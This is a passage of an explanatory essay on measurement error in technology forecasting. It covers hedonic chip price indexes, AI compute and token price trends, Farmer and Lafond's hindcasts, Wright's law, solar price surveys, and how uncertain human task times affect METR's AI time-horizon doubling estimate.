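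### When the measure of performance drifts

A hedonic index misses any improvement that its measure of performance doesn't capture. Until the early 2000s, chip makers raised performance largely by raising clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip takes per second. Then the heat became too hard to remove, and Intel began to put several processor cores on one chip instead. Clock speed stalled, but performance on the SPEC benchmarks kept rising, by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013.

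Byrne and colleagues reran their regressions using seven technical characteristics, including clock speed, number of cores and cache memory, instead of the SPEC score. This made little difference for 2000 to 2004, when prices fell 41% a year. For 2009 to 2013, they fell only 14% a year. In this version, estimated chip quality stayed flat after 2010, much as clock speed did, even though the regression included the number of cores. The table shows how much the choice of index changes the forecast.

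| Index, 2009–2013 | Fall per year | Halving time | Time to one hundredth of today's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official PPI, matched-model | 6% | 11.2 years | 74 years |
| Hedonic, chip characteristics | 14% | 4.6 years | 31 years |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, all prices | 27% | 2.2 years | 15 years |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, early prices | 42% | 1.3 years | 8.5 years |

Byrne and colleagues prefer the SPEC scores because the scores measure what users get from a chip rather than how engineers achieved it. They argue that the slower rate can be right only if the industry's standard benchmark is badly wrong or buyers placed little value on faster chips.

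The Bureau of Labor Statistics also moved to a hedonic model, but a different one. Its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018) describes a regression that always includes the PassMark performance benchmark and adds whichever technical characteristics most improve its price predictions. In the first regression, for January 2018, the numbers of cores and threads had clear effects on price, but the benchmark's effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

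Adams and Sawyer applied a similar model to the last two quarters of 2012 and found that prices fell 3.9% between them, while a matched-model index recorded no change. A fall of that size every quarter would be 15% a year, close to the result that Byrne and colleagues got from technical characteristics. That rate may be too fast for a typical quarter, because Adams and Sawyer picked pairs of quarters in which many chips entered and left the market. The official 6% was very probably too slow, but 42% is at the fast end of the estimates, and the choice of performance measure explains most of the spread among them.

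### AI chips in 2025 and 2026

For the chips that train and run AI systems, Epoch AI now divides the total computing performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, instead of matching models. Improvements therefore count as soon as buyers move to a new generation. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, and at those rates a hundredfold improvement would take 9 to 15 years.

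Epoch's data also show the price of Nvidia's H100 chip falling 7% a year, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. By late 2025, Nvidia's newer GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. A matched-model index that followed only the H100 would have missed this improvement, repeating the PPI's error.

Three years is a short record for a product that improves in jumps. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. A hundredfold improvement would take 79 years at the earlier rate and less than seven at the later one.

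The unit of performance matters here, as it did for Intel. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts operations on 32-bit numbers, which makes old and new chips comparable. But newer chips often support faster, less precise formats, and this series leaves out any gains from using them. Epoch multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. The Federal Reserve (2026) charts the cost of these chips both per unit of computing and per unit of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory.

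Epoch takes its performance figures from specification sheets, which list maximum speeds, and real programs run slower. If the fraction of the maximum speed that programs reach fell by 5% a year, 49% annual growth in specified performance would be 42% in practice, and the hundredfold improvement would come almost two years later.

### The price of using an AI model

AI companies price their models much as Intel priced its chips after 2009. They charge per token (a word or piece of a word), rarely change the price of a model already on sale, and release better models at similar prices. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that from January 2025 to July 2026 the matched-model index fell 7% a year and the hedonic index about 40%, almost the same pair of rates as for microprocessors. But the hedonic estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 10% to 59% a year, so a hundredfold fall in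 price could take anywhere from 5 to 42 years.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, also found that prices fell because new models arrived and not because of price cuts, but they put the fall at about 70% a year. If that rate continued, prices would fall a hundredfold in under four years, compared with nine years at Zhu's central estimate. The two studies cover different periods and build their capability scales from different sets of test scores.

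Zhu tested how far the result depends on the capability scale, which combines the models' scores on many benchmarks. Ten of these benchmarks link older and newer models, and six of the ten showed signs that their questions might have been in the models' training data. Removing the six left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings, but it shrank the measured improvement from older to newer models. In the main version of the index, this slowed the estimated fall in price by a quarter of a halving a year, which could be chance. In two versions that treat measurement error differently, it slowed the fall by 0.6 and 0.7 halvings a year, which is unlikely to be chance. A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly and still give the wrong slope if it exaggerates how much better the newer ones are.

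## Fifty-three technologies: how wrong extrapolated slopes have been

Even correctly measured prices can produce a poor forecast, because progress may later speed up or slow down. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly cost records for 66 technologies and tested how well past trends had predicted later costs. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Milk became about 2% cheaper each year, transistors 39% and DNA sequencing 57%. The 13 they dropped include crude oil and nuclear electricity.

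Farmer and Lafond used hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates using only the data available then. At each possible date, they estimated the trend from the five latest yearly changes in cost, extended it over all the later years on record and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

The choice of technologies probably makes extrapolation look slightly more accurate than it was. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record, including the years they were forecasting, to judge whether it was improving. A technology that improved for a decade and then stalled was less likely to be included, but a forecaster at the time couldn't have known to leave it out.

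### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond assumed that the logarithm of the cost follows a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. Statisticians call it the drift, but it is a real trend, unrelated to drift in the measurements. The shocks have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K. The logarithms are natural, so a K of 0.15 means a typical shock moves the cost by about 15%.

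In this model, shocks have permanent effects. If a shortage raises the price by 15% and progress then resumes at its usual rate, every later price is 15% higher than it would have been. A regression of log cost on time instead assumes that each year's departure from the line disappears by the next year. A forecaster using this model therefore starts from the latest cost, not the fitted line, and extends the average yearly change.

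Such a forecast can be wrong because new shocks arrive after the forecast date and because old shocks distorted the estimate of μ. Over τ years the new shocks add up, and since each is independent with variance K², their sum has variance K²τ. The estimate of μ is an average of m yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecaster multiplies that estimate by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Old and new shocks are independent, so the variances add:

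variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two parts are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. Beyond that point, the slope error is the larger part. With five yearly changes, it makes up half of the variance at five years and 80% at 20 years. With 33 yearly changes, its share at 20 years is 38%.

### Larger errors than independent shocks would give

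In the hindcasts, the squared errors grew with the distance of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond concluded that shocks spill over into the following year. In the revised model, the change in log cost in year t is

μ + v(t) + θ × v(t − 1)

where v is a new, independent shock each year and θ is the fraction of it that returns a year later. The variance of the forecast error becomes

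K² ÷ (1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

With θ = 0 this is the earlier formula. Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63, which makes the variance of a long-range forecast from a long record 1.9 times what it would be if the shocks were independent. They picked this value to match the size of the errors, so the overall match is expected, but the same value also fitted forecasts from one to 20 years ahead. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gave only 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. Most of the records are too short to estimate θ well.

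These variances imply errors in forecast dates. Farmer and Lafond found that K is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost, so a typical shock to a fast-improving technology is about 0.8 of an average year's progress. Dividing the forecast error by the yearly trend gives the error in years of progress, shown here for θ = 0.63.

| Yearly changes used to estimate the trend | Typical error 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
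|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| 16 | 3 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| 33 | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |

"Typical" means one standard deviation, so about a third of forecasts should miss by more. A steeper trend reduces the effect of a level error. It doesn't reduce these errors, because the technologies that improved faster in these records also had larger shocks.

When Farmer and Lafond estimated trends from longer records, using up to 16 yearly changes, the forecast errors shrank about as much as they should if each technology's underlying trend stays constant. Including older data improved the forecasts, which is relevant to choosing a starting year for AI trends, although the AI records are much shorter. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, but few of the records are long enough to test this well.

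### A forecast for solar panels

Farmer and Lafond applied the model to solar modules, the panels without their mountings and electronics. A module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Its log price had fallen by an average of 0.10 a year over the previous 33 years, with K = 0.15. Extending the trend to 2030 gives about $0.15 per watt. One standard deviation either way is a factor of 2.8, which gives a range of $0.05 to $0.42. They estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. If the shocks were independent, the chance would be only about 1%.

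At the average rate, module prices take ten years to fall by a factor of 2.8. The date at which modules reach $0.15 is therefore uncertain by about a decade in either direction, even with 33 years of data. This uncertainty is larger than one would expect from the table because solar prices were unusually erratic. They moved far from the trend in the early 2000s, which raised the estimate of K.

### Two observations set the slope

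The average yearly change is the sum of all the changes divided by their number. In the sum, each year's log cost appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first and last. Everything in between cancels:

estimated μ = (last log cost − first log cost) ÷ m

Misreading a cost in the middle of the record does not change the slope, because it makes one adjacent yearly change too large and the other too small by the same amount. Misreading the last cost by u, measured on the log scale, changes the slope by u/m and the forecast's starting point by u, so the forecast τ years ahead is off by u(1 + τ/m). For a forecast as long as the record, a twofold error in the last cost becomes a fourfold error in the predicted cost, while the same error in the first cost becomes a twofold error in the opposite direction.

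Least squares spreads the influence over all the points. In the invented series of five AI systems, whose horizon doubles every seven months, suppose again that a tester overstates one horizon twofold. For a milestone six doublings beyond the last system, the forecast date is wrong by these amounts:

| System overstated | Least-squares line | Slope from first and last, starting at last |
|---|---|---|
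| First | 12 months late | 14 months late |
| Second | 5 months late | no error |
| Third | 1 month early | no error |
| Fourth | 6 months early | no error |
| Last | 10.5 months early | 14 months early |

The difference is greater in a long record. Suppose the earliest of the 34 solar prices were twice the true value. The true fall in log price would then be 0.079 a year, not 0.10, and a tenfold fall would take 29 years instead of the 23 the forecaster expected. If the slope of 0.10 came from least squares, the same error would delay the tenfold fall by less than one year.

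Whether least squares or the two end points give the better slope depends on the source of the scatter. If the scatter is all independent measurement noise, the end-point slope of a 34-year record has six times the variance of the least-squares slope. If it all comes from independent shocks with lasting effects, the least-squares slope has only 17% more variance than the end-point slope. For estimating the slope alone, least squares is therefore the safer choice when the source of the scatter is unknown.

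The weakness of regression on time is its starting point. After several lasting shocks in one direction, the fitted line can be far from the current cost, and a forecast that starts on the line is off by that whole gap from the outset. Farmer and Lafond found that their method was more accurate on average than regression on time, especially a few years ahead, when the starting point matters most. A forecaster could also combine the two by taking the slope from least squares and starting from the latest cost, although any error in that cost would then carry over in full to the forecast level.

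Research on economic forecasts gives some further support for starting from the latest value. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that a random walk gave reasonably reliable ranges 10 and 25 years ahead for economic series in which shocks plausibly last. West and Lunsford (2025), in *Random Walk Forecasts of Stationary Processes Have Low Bias*, found that even where shocks fade, random-walk forecasts generally had an average error a tenth to a half that of a suitable model fitted to the levels. But a low average error doesn't make each forecast accurate, because large errors in opposite directions cancel.

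### Telling lasting shocks from measurement noise

An unusually high price in the latest data might reflect a real shortage or a bad survey. If the latest solar price is measured at 15% above trend, mistaking a real, lasting rise for noise makes the forecast date 1.4 years too early, and the opposite mistake makes it 1.4 years too late. Both figures exclude any effect on the slope.

The changes that follow a high reading help to tell the two apart. Measurement noise reverses itself. A price recorded too high makes that year's change too large and the next year's too small, so if noise around a steady trend is the only source of scatter, successive changes have a correlation of −0.5. Lasting, independent shocks give a correlation of zero. If both are present, with noise of variance s² in each reading, the correlation is

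−s² ÷ (K² + 2s²)

After setting aside eight doubtful estimates, Farmer and Lafond found a positive θ, and so a positive correlation, for 35 of the remaining 45 technologies. Measurement noise would make the correlation negative, so real shocks seem to outweigh it in most of the records. Some noise may still be hidden, because many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk itself creates a positive correlation.

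One record can rarely show whether its scatter comes from measurement noise or lasting shocks. With 16 yearly changes, the estimated correlation between successive changes has a standard error of about 0.25, so a true value of −0.3 is hard to distinguish from zero. A forecaster can also compare changes over different intervals. Lasting shocks give ten-year changes ten times the variance around the trend that one-year changes have, whereas noise adds the same 2s² to both. The most direct check is to measure the same thing twice, because if two surveys disagree about the price in the same year, at least one is wrong.

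Hindcasting can't reveal a measurement drift that continues at the same rate, because it compares a forecast with later figures from the same series, and both contain the drift. Television price records, for example, don't adjust for better pictures. A forecaster could predict the price of a set correctly every year and still be wrong about how fast the price of a given quality changes, as with the official price index for microprocessors. A forecaster therefore has to check separately whether the measurements track the quantity of interest.

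### Time or production

Farmer and Lafond predicted costs from the passage of time alone. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had earlier compared six formulas on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. One was the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, proposed by Theodore Wright for aircraft in 1936, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The rest used yearly production, a one-year delay or combinations of these variables.

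Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. The ranking of the other formulas was not very stable. *Patterns of technological evolution* (Farmer, 2009) presented a preliminary test on fewer technologies, in which a formula that combined cumulative and yearly production did slightly better than Wright's law. On the full set, that formula was among the worst at long range. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the formulas.

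The near tie has an explanation that Devendra Sahal proposed in 1979. If cost falls exponentially at rate b while cumulative production grows exponentially at rate a, then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −b/a, which is Wright's law. In the data, production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, so the two laws made nearly the same predictions. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of hindcasts.

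Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law and data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of solar electricity for homes. They predicted 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. At the forecast rate of decline, the expected error equals about six years of progress in either direction in 2020 and about 15 years in 2030. Because they fitted their line by least squares, the forecast for the first year drops well below the latest price. Material shortages had raised prices, and industry experts expected the increase to be temporary.

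To get a date from Wright's law, a forecaster must also predict production, so an error in the growth rate of production adds another slope error. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of the Oxford group's models of cost and performance and proposes further research. The estimates from the 53 technologies remain a useful benchmark, but the group now also forecasts how widely people adopt a technology. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) replaces steady exponential growth with S-curves, which level off. Its 90% range for yearly solar generation in 2050 runs from 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours, a factor of 16.

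### Two surveys of the same solar panels

Users of Wright's law usually state the slope as a progress ratio, the fraction of the old cost that remains after cumulative production doubles. With a ratio of 0.80, each doubling makes the product 20% cheaper. Farmer's slides included two data sets for solar modules, with progress ratios of 0.74 and 0.83, which he credited to a 2006 article by Gregory Nemet.

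The comparison also appears in an earlier version, Nemet (2005), *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model*. Nemet fitted curves to the two most comprehensive world surveys of module prices, by Paul Maycock and by the firm Strategies Unlimited. Maycock's prices gave the ratio of 0.74 and the firm's gave 0.83. Nemet then calculated when modules would reach $0.30 per watt if the industry grew 15% a year, and got 2039 with Maycock's data and 2067 with Strategies Unlimited's. The $0.30 figure is a middling estimate of the price at which modules could compete with conventional electricity.

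Most of those 28 years come from the difference in slope. If cumulative production grows 15% a year, it doubles every five years. A tenfold fall in price then takes 38 years at a ratio of 0.74 and 61 years at 0.83. Both data sets describe the same industry, so real shocks can't explain the gap.

Nemet noted that the two surveys differed most in the 1970s. That decade is at the beginning of the record, where errors strongly affect the slope of a fitted line. Around 1980, the fitted curve also shifted to a lower path, and forecasts made before then had predicted much faster progress than occurred.

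The progress ratio has an even larger effect on estimates of the investment a technology needs before it can compete. Farmer's slides include figures from a 2003 presentation by Richard Duke for the investment needed to make an energy technology as cheap as coal: $30 billion at a progress ratio of 0.75, $60 billion at 0.80 and $300 billion at 0.85.

A tenfold increase is plausible because the required production rises steeply with the ratio. To cut a cost to a quarter, manufacturers need 28 times the original cumulative production at a ratio of 0.75, 74 times at 0.80 and 370 times at 0.85. If cumulative production grows 15% a year, reaching those levels takes 24, 31 and 42 years. The date changes much less than the bill because it depends on how many times cumulative production must double, while the bill depends on the amount produced.

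Forecasters can reduce this uncertainty by giving less weight to the readings they trust least. Van Sark, in *Accuracy of progress ratios*, did so for prices of Dutch solar systems from 1992 to 2002. The resulting progress ratio was 0.876 ± 0.010, with a smaller error than an unweighted fit gave. Even with that margin, halving the price could take anywhere from 4.8 to 5.7 doublings of production, with a central estimate of 5.2. Weighting would help with the two world surveys only if the forecaster knew that the prices from the 1970s were the doubtful ones.

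## METR's 2025 time-horizon trend: uncertain human times

The time horizon of AI systems is based on how long people need for a task. This is less definite than the solar prices on which the surveys disagreed, because it depends on who attempts the task, how well they know the material and when they give up. Kwa and colleagues nevertheless argued that errors in these times matter little for a forecast, because they mostly affect the level of the trend. Whether this is right depends on how the human times are used in the calculation.

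### From timed people to a trend line

The study used 170 tasks from three sets. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script in a list of four files. Ninety-seven come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. One 9-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An 8-hour task is to write graphics-chip code that makes a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster. The remaining seven, from a set called RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of 8 hours.

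Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity made more than 800 timed attempts, or baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. They had about five years of experience on average. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the single-step tasks but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones. Kwa and colleagues set each task's length to the geometric mean of its successful times (their average on a log scale). For 21 HCAST tasks, they used a researcher's estimate instead.

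AI systems then attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each system's results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human length of the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half for any β. With β = 1, the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. A system with o3's horizon of 110 minutes would then complete 67% of tasks that take people 55 minutes and 33% of tasks that take them 220 minutes.

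The horizons of the twelve leading systems range from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3. The least-squares line through these horizons gives a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240).

The formula depends only on the ratio of task length t to horizon h, so if every task length is too long by a factor of k, every horizon will be too long by the same factor. This is a level error, which leaves the slope of the trend line unchanged because only errors that differ between tasks can affect it.

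### Errors that all systems share

METR's horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. It estimates a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends of that interval are 3.5 doublings apart, which is about two years of progress at 207 days per doubling.

Much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Two tasks that each take people an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system. If METR picked tasks that are easy for AI systems, all the horizons would be too long, and the trend line would be too high but have the same slope. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in the horizon of any one system. This reasoning assumes that the same tasks are hard for different AI systems, and their data support that assumption. After allowing for task length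 and each system's overall ability, the systems' results on individual tasks still have an average correlation of 0.38.

A correlation of 0.38 means that the systems share only part of the sampling error. If all twelve shared it completely, it would add nothing to the uncertainty of the doubling time. GPT-2's horizon depends on the single-step tasks, while o3's depends mostly on tasks that take hours. If the sampled long tasks happened to be easy, the recent systems' horizons would rise, GPT-2's would not change, and the trend line would be steeper.

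GPT-2 has particular influence on the fitted trend because it is the oldest system. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in 2026, said that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, because the slope is much the same. For twelve systems spread evenly over the six years, the doubling time would be about 192 days with a 0.5-second horizon and 212 days with a 3-second horizon, and the forecast date for a one-month horizon would differ by about seven months. The difference is probably larger in the real data, because seven of the twelve systems date from 2024 and 2025, so GPT-2 is further from the average date.

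### The date of a one-month horizon

Kwa and colleagues forecast when the time horizon would reach one working month (167 hours). To test the forecast, they randomly changed the data 10,000 times for each source of error and recorded how far the forecast date moved.

METR used bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of tasks. It drew a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, so that some appeared twice and others not at all, and repeated the whole analysis. It did the same with the AI systems' runs, since a system may fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next. In an earlier version of the study, METR attributed most of the uncertainty to tasks and runs together. Another row shows the effect of redrawing the AI systems, because a line through twelve points can depend heavily on a few of them.

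The row for methodological choices covers ten combinations of settings, which vary the strength of regularization and whether families of similar tasks get less weight. Kwa and colleagues found that the fit was not sensitive to these choices. The regularization mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 shows that these choices can matter more once systems approach the limit of the task set, which by then held about 230 tasks.

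To test the effect of random noise in the human times, METR multiplied every task length by a random factor drawn from the observed spread of baseline times. METR reported that this had minimal impact, although the noise is large. It later estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, a typical error of 1.1 doublings. But each horizon depends on many tasks. If 25 tasks determined it equally, independent errors of that size would average out to about a fifth of a doubling, or 47 days of progress.

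The last row uses only the systems from 2024 and 2025, and it changes the date most. If progress followed that trend, the date would have about a 50% chance of falling in late 2026 or 2027. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a trend based on seven systems, but growth has since been closer to it than to the long-run trend. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, in November 2026.

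Kwa and colleagues give inconsistent ranges for when the long-run trend reaches a one-month horizon. The range is mid-2028 to mid-2031 in their introduction and mid-2028 to mid-2030 in their discussion. In their section on extrapolation, the central estimate is mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

The narrower range fits METR's doubling times better. A central estimate of mid-2029 implies that the fitted line stood at about one hour in April 2025, 7.4 doublings below the milestone. When its slope changes, a least-squares line pivots around the average date of its data. If the systems are evenly spaced in time, using the two ends of the 95% interval for the doubling time moves the crossing date to early 2028 or late summer 2030. An 80% interval should be narrower, so it can't plausibly reach mid-2031. That date may be left over from the earlier version, whose central estimate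 was late 2029. The calculations below use a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030, centred on mid-2029.

None of these figures include uncertainty about whether the trend will change or whether results on tidy test tasks carry over to real work. Kwa and colleagues say these two questions account for most of their uncertainty.

### Testing the claim about a tenfold error

METR's rule of thumb is that measurements wrong by a factor of ten would change the arrival date by around two years. This is correct for a level error, which multiplies every horizon by the same factor, because a factor of ten is 3.32 doublings, and these take 1.9 years at 207 days each. If all the measured horizons were ten times too long, the central date would move from mid-2029 to mid-2031.

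Kwa and colleagues also use OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, to show that an error in the doubling time can shift a forecast more than an error in the current horizon. Reaching a one-month horizon would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the 218-day doubling time they use for the example. Halving o1's horizon adds 0.6 years to that, while doubling the doubling time adds 4.8 years.

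The claim fails if the tenfold error builds up along the series. Suppose that GPT-2's horizon is right, o3's is ten times too long and the error grows steadily in between. The line rises by 10.9 doublings over the record, but 3.3 of them would be spurious, and the true doubling time would be 298 days. The one-month horizon would arrive in early 2034, 4.6 years later than forecast. If instead o3's horizon were right and GPT-2's were ten times too short, it would arrive in spring 2031, 1.9 years later than forecast, entirely because the true slope would be shallower.

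### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues found the largest discrepancy in human times in METR's own work. They compared how long real issues from one of METR's code repositories took the repository's maintainers, who knew the code, and outside contractors, who didn't. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI systems performed as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. One issue, which involved writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. Three AI systems failed to complete it in about 30 attempts.

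METR's horizons count the hours a skilled person new to the project would need. To forecast when AI systems will do a month of a maintainer's work, one could divide every horizon by 5 to 18. This lowers the horizons by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings and delays the forecast date by 1.3 to 2.4 years.

This calculation assumes that contractors are slower by the same factor on tasks of every length, and the few data suggest otherwise:

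| Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 88 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 | 93 minutes |

The differences between contractors' and maintainers' times vary less than the ratios, as one would expect if contractors mainly need an hour or so to get to know the code. If the difference stayed near 90 minutes, it would be less than 1% of a 167-hour task, and the forecast date would hardly change. Measured in maintainers' hours, the early horizons would then shrink proportionally more than the later ones, making the trend steeper. (Time estimates for SWE-bench Verified, another set of coding tasks, have the same problem.) But there are only four comparisons between contractors and maintainers, the contractor's work on the longest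 issue was not good enough to merge, and a month-long project probably takes more getting used to than a 20-minute repair. A delay of 1.3 to 2.4 years is best treated as the high end.

Most METR tasks need little background knowledge, which reduces the problem. The people METR timed are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes the measured task lengths shorter.

### Asking for 80% success

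A user may want an AI system that succeeds more than half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at 80% success are 4 to 6 times shorter than those at 50%, but double at almost the same rate, every 204 days. On these figures, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 80% success 1.1 to 1.4 years after reaching it at 50%.

The 50% and 80% horizons have similar doubling times, but this isn't an independent check on the human times, because both horizons are calculated from them. In the logistic formula, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the fitted slope. Similar doubling times therefore show only that β changed little from older to newer systems.

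### The reanalysis of November 2026

METR's calculation treats each task length as exact, but the lengths are uncertain. Many tasks have only a few successful attempts, some people failed, and METR estimated the lengths of some tasks because nobody completed them. Allowing for this uncertainty in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis always changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

A 10% change in the 207-day doubling time is 21 days per doubling, or about five months over the 7.4 doublings to a one-month horizon. The confidence intervals of the horizons became 14% wider, which on a log scale would turn a twofold margin of error into one of about 2.2. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Treated as an error that shifts all horizons by the same factor, this brings the forecast date forward by two and a half to four months.

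The reanalysis also included a 2.3-fold systematic error, which would not change the slope if it affected all tasks alike. The adjustment for failed attempts is a more informative test of the slope, because people fail more often on long tasks.

Tomas Korenblit fitted another model that allows for errors in the human times. Korenblit first assumed that estimated task lengths are typically wrong by a factor of about 2.2. After Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, reported how estimates compared with real baselines, Korenblit raised the factor to 3.5, which changed the results little.

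### Counting only successful attempts

People who fail a task have often spent longer on it than those who succeed, so leaving them out of the average makes the task look shorter than it is. Suppose four people would need 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours to finish a task, but the tester stops everyone after 8 hours. The geometric mean for the two who finish is 5.7 hours, half the true mean of 11.3. On a task that takes the same four people a few minutes each, everybody finishes, so the average is right.

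METR encouraged people to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* adds that METR mostly cut attempts off at eight hours, and its author distrusts the baselines for this reason. The success rates, 95% on the single-step tasks and 51% on the longer ones, are consistent with this account.

The bias makes the horizons of recent systems too short and barely affects the oldest ones, so it flattens the trend line and makes the forecast dates too late. ErnestScribbler's figures give a rough idea of its size. If the newest horizons should be 47% longer, the oldest are correct, and the error grows steadily in between, then the true doubling time is 197 days and the one-month horizon arrives about six months earlier than forecast.

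Even that may overstate the bias. Kwa explains that METR left out the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to task length. A standard correction would treat a failure after three hours as evidence that the task takes more than three hours. If the person had worked fast enough but misread the instructions, the correction would make the task look longer than it is.

### Stronger people on harder tasks

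METR tried to match people with suitable tasks. If the most skilled people attempted the hardest tasks, the recorded lengths of those tasks are too short relative to the easy ones. This bias would also flatten the line. ErnestScribbler considers it the only bias that could change the doubling time and can't be tested with the available data, and has asked METR for the data needed.

Kwa and colleagues checked how far their results depend on the skill of the people they timed. They repeated the analysis using only people whose abilities they were confident in. They also repeated it on the tasks with at least two baselines, using the best time for each task and then the worst. The results were largely robust. But the best and worst times on a task both come from people METR had matched to that task, so comparing the two can't show whether the people on the hard tasks were stronger as a group.

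In a direct test, the same people would attempt both short and long tasks. The analyst could then estimate each person's speed and adjust the task lengths for it. This would be expensive because each attempt at a long task takes a skilled person a day or more.

### Noise among the longest tasks

Random noise in the human times can also tilt the trend line in the opposite direction. The most extreme noisy measurements are usually exaggerated, so the tasks with the longest recorded times probably take people less time than recorded. METR concluded that this inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest systems, which depend on those tasks.

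The analysis added further noise to the task lengths to see how the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest system of March 2026, responded. Extrapolating back to zero noise suggested that the recorded horizon should be about 30% shorter, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. A simpler check, which capped all task lengths at 8 hours, shortened recent horizons by 10% to 15% and affected older systems less.

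If bias in the 2025 record grew steadily until the newest horizons needed a 30% cut, the true doubling time would be 217 days and a one-month horizon would arrive about six months later than forecast. With a 60% cut, the doubling time would be 236 days and the delay would be 17 months. The bias was probably smaller in 2025, because o3's horizon was further from the longest tasks in the set.

Estimated lengths add to the uncertainty for the longest tasks. METR puts 80% of estimates within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for single baselines. By Barry's rough count, only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have baseline times. The other 25 or so have estimated times, and averaging over them doesn't remove any error the estimates share.

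Horizons between 2 and 30 minutes are uncertain even if the human times are exact. Nguyen and Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 systems to estimate how the difficulty of a task for AI systems rises with the time it takes humans, and found that it hardly rises in this range. A small gain in ability can therefore move a horizon from a few minutes to nearly half an hour. The systems with such horizons, from GPT-4 to the Claude models of 2024, were released fairly close to the average date of the series, so errors in their horizons change the slope of the trend line less than errors for the earliest and latest systems.

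### How far the wide range of tasks protects the slope

In response to concerns about errors related to task length, Kwa points to the tasks' roughly 10,000-fold range in length. The table shows what the true doubling time would be if the measured one is 207 days and the error grows evenly on the log scale across that range.

| Error in the longest tasks relative to the shortest | True doubling time if long tasks are recorded as too short | If long tasks are recorded as too long |
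|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 193 days | 224 days |
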